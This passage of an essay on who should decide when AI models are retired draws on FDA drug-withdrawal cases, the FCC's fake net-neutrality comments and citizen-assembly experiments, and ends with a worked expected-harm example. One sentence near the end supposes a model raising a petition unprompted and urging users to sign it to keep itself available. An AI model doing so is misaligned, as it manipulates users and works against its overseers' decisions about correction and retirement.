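Hamburg's decision is a good example of how to hear people without treating their views as votes. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (Herder, 2023) describes the firewall the FDA put between her and the staff who wanted to revoke the approval. The staff had to argue their case at the hearing, as Genentech did, and she could discuss it with them only on the formal record. Her 69-page decision addressed patients' concerns at length. An AI company could set up a similar process, with its safety staff on one side, users on the other, and a decision-maker who talks to neither in private.

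But the process was exhausting, and many patients were still angry. One official told Herder it had been "Armageddon". Herder concludes that the FDA now prefers to give companies several chances to withdraw a failed drug voluntarily, and holds a public hearing only as a last resort. So resisting one campaign can make a regulator more reluctant to try to force another withdrawal.

The FDA was less firm with eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. The drug's key study had 12 patients. More than a thousand people attended a public meeting in April 2016, many of them patients and relatives who wanted the FDA to approve it. All the scientists who had reviewed the clinical studies opposed approval. Woodcock, who had met patient groups repeatedly, overruled the scientists, partly because she feared that the company would run out of money before anyone could learn whether the drug worked.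 The company then won approval for two similar drugs before anyone had confirmed that eteplirsen helped patients.

Observers can't always tell whether pressure changed a decision. In Australia, an expert committee recommended a public subsidy for infliximab, a drug for Crohn's disease, on the fifth application. Campaigners had delivered a 25,000-signature petition, and *Medicines and the media* quotes a newspaper that called the decision a "backflip following extensive lobbying". The newspaper may have been right, but a fifth application can also offer better evidence or a lower price.

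Herder's more radical proposal is to let a body independent of the FDA and the industry decide which conditionally approved drugs have shown enough benefit to stay on the market. An agency has to admit a mistake to remove a drug it approved. A company that launched a model and sold subscriptions to it has an even stronger reason to avoid admitting a mistake, which is a good argument for letting an independent panel review safety decisions.

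### Twenty-two million comments

The FDA could read 450 submissions about Avastin, but in 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. These rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. In 2021, the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

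People on both sides of the net neutrality debate faked comments to the FCC. Broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments, and Law&Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* reports that these used real people's names and details without their knowledge. According to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, a single California college student who supported net neutrality apparently submitted about 7.7 million.

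With so many fakes, the totals were useless as a measure of opinion. If all the comments had split 80% to 20%, every comment in the majority could have been fake. Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, pointed out that investigators caught this fraud because it was fairly crude, whereas AI can produce huge numbers of comments that look genuine.

Unlike the commission, a developer can limit a vote to accounts that used the model before the dispute began. This would exclude most invented people, but it wouldn't remove the model's influence on real users, which is the more serious problem when they are voting on whether to keep the model.

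### Asking a random sample

With random selection, people can't improve their chances of being included by sending more messages. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried this in 2023 in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on written principles it calls a constitution. In the experiment, about 1,000 American adults, selected to resemble the population, proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements.

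The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a new constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own, and trained a small model on it. The model did as well as a comparison model on tests of language and maths, and showed less social bias. Members of the public can therefore help write a model's rules without making it less capable. But Anthropic still set the question and controlled what happened to the answers, and nobody asked participants which models to retire.

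OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Model Spec drew on a similar exercise, in which about 1,000 people around the world judged possible chatbot responses. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes a more ambitious version, in which citizen assemblies around the world would discuss AI and report to a United Nations meeting in 2027.

A general sample has a serious weakness when few people use the model in dispute. If a fraction $q$ of people depend on the model, the probability that a random assembly of $n$ people includes none of them is

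$$(1-q)^n.$$

If one ChatGPT user in a thousand depends on a model, an assembly of 100 users has a 90% chance of including none of these people, and even an assembly of 1,000 has a 37% chance. The assembly might then consider their loss only in the abstract. A developer could solve this by drawing separate samples from the public and from the model's users. The public sample could advise on how flattering a default model may be, and the model's users could advise on how to make that model's retirement easier.

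### What the law requires now

The law mostly lets developers decide which models to retire, and focuses on safety and how companies treat their customers. China has the most specific rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

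A provider that ends such a service entirely must tell users in advance or, if it can't, publish a notice promptly. The rules don't set a minimum notice period. Providers must let users copy their chat history and must answer complaints. If a provider finds that its service poses a major safety risk, it must act, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service. Providers also mustn't cater to users so much that it makes them dependent and damages their real relationships.

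These rules would do little for users like those who defended GPT-4o. The duty to give notice applies when a whole service ends, but OpenAI replaced a model and kept ChatGPT running. New technology that significantly changes a service requires a new safety assessment, but users have no vote in it. The rules also exclude work assistants, and Latham & Watkins think the rules probably don't apply to providers outside China. The maximum fine is about $30,000, though the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

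A 2019 EU consumer directive on digital content and services restricts changes to a continuing service that go beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed. The contract must allow such a change and give a valid reason for it. If the change harms the customer's use of the service more than slightly, the company must give reasonable advance notice, and the customer can cancel without charge within 30 days unless the company lets them keep the unmodified version at no extra cost. A subscriber might use these rules to challenge the removal of a favourite model, but a court would have to decide how much the removal harmed their use of the service. A subscriber who won could only cancel, unless the company chose to keep the old model available.

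Contracts add little protection for users. In its December 2024 consumer terms, OpenAI promised notice and a refund of prepaid fees if it discontinued its services, but retiring one model doesn't discontinue ChatGPT. US law also prohibits companies from deceiving customers, and in February 2026 the #keep4o movement asked the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate committee to investigate OpenAI for deception. A case would depend on what OpenAI had promised and whether subscribers paid because of it, and a win would be more likely to produce refunds than to bring back GPT-4o.

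California's and New York's laws on companion chatbots require reminders that the user is talking to a machine and procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. They don't require notice when a company retires a model. Bills before Congress in late 2026 would let the government block dangerous models, including ones people already use, but that power wouldn't let it force a company to keep a model available.

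The campaign has also reached the United Nations, which held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, the #keep4o submission argues that AI policy favours people with credentials and institutional backing over those the decisions affect. IT-Online reported more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals, so filing one doesn't imply that any government agreed. The meeting's official page, the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describes a forum for exchanging good practice and finding common approaches, and doesn't mention retired models. Delegations from 163 countries attended, but they had no power to order OpenAI to do anything.

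### Four questions for different people

A developer who decides to withdraw a model usually answers several questions at once, and no single group is best placed to answer all of them.

| Question | Who should decide | Who should check the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent safety withdrawal | The internal safety body, or a regulator | An independent panel, within weeks |
| Retraining of harmful behaviour | The internal safety body, after public advice on disputed values | An independent panel |
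| Commercial retirement | Management, under published criteria | An independent panel, but only on whether management followed them |
| Terms of transition | A random sample of the model's users, within a fixed budget | Management, which must publish its reasons for any refusal |

**Urgent safety withdrawal.** If a model is hurting people now, the company can't wait for an assembly to meet. The safety body should be able to suspend the model without management's permission, and a regulator should be able to order a suspension if the company does nothing. This is compatible with all three views, since each makes allowance for dangerous models.

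A company with this power would be tempted to describe an unpopular commercial retirement as a safety measure. An independent panel should therefore review every suspension within about 30 days, behind a firewall like the one in the Avastin case. It could confirm the suspension, lift it, or let the model return with restrictions, as Lotronex did. Management shouldn't be able to restore the model on its own, because campaigners would then pressure management instead.

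Some faults, such as missing clear signs that a teenager is suicidal, need no public debate, and the safety body should have the model retrained. People disagree more about how warm a chatbot should be or how often it should contradict them, and AI companies have no special authority on those questions. A sample of the public could advise on acceptable limits before any campaign starts, and the safety body could turn that advice into tests.

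The three views differ on what the old model's users should get. Someone who favours fixed criteria would treat their reports as evidence and apply the same tests. Those who want users to have a say would consult them separately, which seems right if retraining might break something they rely on. But these users shouldn't control the default, which affects many more people. Supporters of continued access would offer the unmodified version to those who want it, which works well for a change in tone but defeats the purpose of retraining if the original behaviour was harming them.

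The three views disagree most about commercial retirement, when a safe model costs too much to run or clutters the menu. Management knows the costs and has to pay them, so it should make the decision. Someone who favours fixed criteria would have management write the rules in advance and let someone without a revenue target apply them. People who want users to have a say ask for consultation first, and a few want a veto. Supporters of continued access don't much mind who removes a model from the menu as long as people can still use it.

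The panel could settle the factual disputes by auditing usage claims, such as OpenAI's 0.1% figure, and checking what users' proposals would cost. In May 2026, for example, #Keep4o Community proposed an extra subscription with a daily allowance of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), or 200,000 at a higher price. Management could still refuse such a proposal, but it would have to say whether it refused because the price didn't cover the cost or for another reason.

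Users should have the most influence over the terms of transition, because they know what they need to switch models and their choices impose little on anyone else. Management could set aside a fixed sum for each retirement and let a random sample of the model's users decide how to spend it. They might choose longer notice for everyone, better tools for exporting their work, or slow access to the old model for a few people who have no good substitute. A minimum notice period would apply whatever they chose. Someone who favours fixed criteria could accept this arrangement as long as the sum didn't grow with the size of the protest.

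A lasting relationship with users may also improve their advice. An FDA official told Herder that AIDS activists were at first willing to take almost any drug, but after working with the agency for some years they came to oppose drugs with worse side effects and little benefit. But patients can also influence the agency. After its leaders met Alzheimer's patient groups, the FDA reported that patients would accept some uncertainty about whether a new drug, aducanumab, worked, and then approved it without clinical evidence that it treated the disease. A user panel should therefore have no power over safety decisions, however well it works with the staff who make them.

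### A model with 500,000 users

Suppose a model has 500,000 regular users, and a comparison with its successor suggests that it causes 480 extra serious crises a year. The evidence is moderate, and the safety body puts the chance that the effect is real at 40%. After this becomes public, 40,000 people sign a petition to keep the model, and many add a message that the model helped write.

The safety body needs to consider the harm from removing the model as well as the harm from keeping it. Suppose removing it today would cause 60 crises among people who depend on it, while removing it after three months of warning and help would cause 20. During those months, the company could halve any harm the model was doing by closing it to new users and sending conversations about self-harm to a newer model. Three months is also long enough for a better study, which we assume here would give the right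 answer.

| Course of action | Crises if the harm is real | Crises if it isn't | Expected crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it today | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Remove it in three months, with no restrictions | 140 | 20 | 68 |
| Remove it in three months, with restrictions | 80 | 20 | 44 |
| Restrict it, study it, and remove it in three months only if the harm is real | 80 | 0 | 32 |
| Keep it for a year, with no restrictions | 480 | 0 | 192 |

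The best course on these numbers is to restrict the model and study it. If $p$ is the probability that the harm is real, restricting the model leads to an expected $80p$ crises, compared with 60 for removing it today. Immediate removal is better when $p$ is above 75%, so the safety body should publish that threshold and remove the model if early results put $p$ above it.

The estimate of 60 crises from sudden removal is the least certain number, because nobody has measured anything like it. If the true figure were 10, the company should remove the model today even with a 40% chance of harm. A trial of gradual withdrawal would therefore help the safety body as well as users.

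The petition doesn't directly affect any of these numbers, but staff should still test its claims about the successor, and the company should fix any fault they confirm before anyone has to switch. Staff should also ask some signatories for permission to read the conversations in which the model helped them. If the model raised the petition unprompted and urged them to sign, the safety body has found a behaviour to remove by retraining, although this wouldn't show that the model causes crises.

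On the first day, the company should tell users about the restrictions, the possible removal date and the results that would cancel the removal. A random sample of users can start planning the transition straight away, since some may want to leave regardless of what the study finds.

If the study confirms the harm, the safety body should remove the model on the announced date, with no legacy access, unless a retrained version passes its tests. If the study finds no harm, the company should lift the restrictions, and management can treat any later retirement as a commercial decision.

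A real study might leave the probability at 60%. With the restrictions still in place, keeping the model for another year would then cause an expected 144 crises, or about one for every 3,500 users. Safety staff can estimate that figure, but they have no special expertise in judging whether the help and pleasure that 3,500 people get from a model justify one expected crisis a year. The independent panel should decide that after hearing from samples of both the public and the model's users, since relatives and strangers may suffer in a crisis too.
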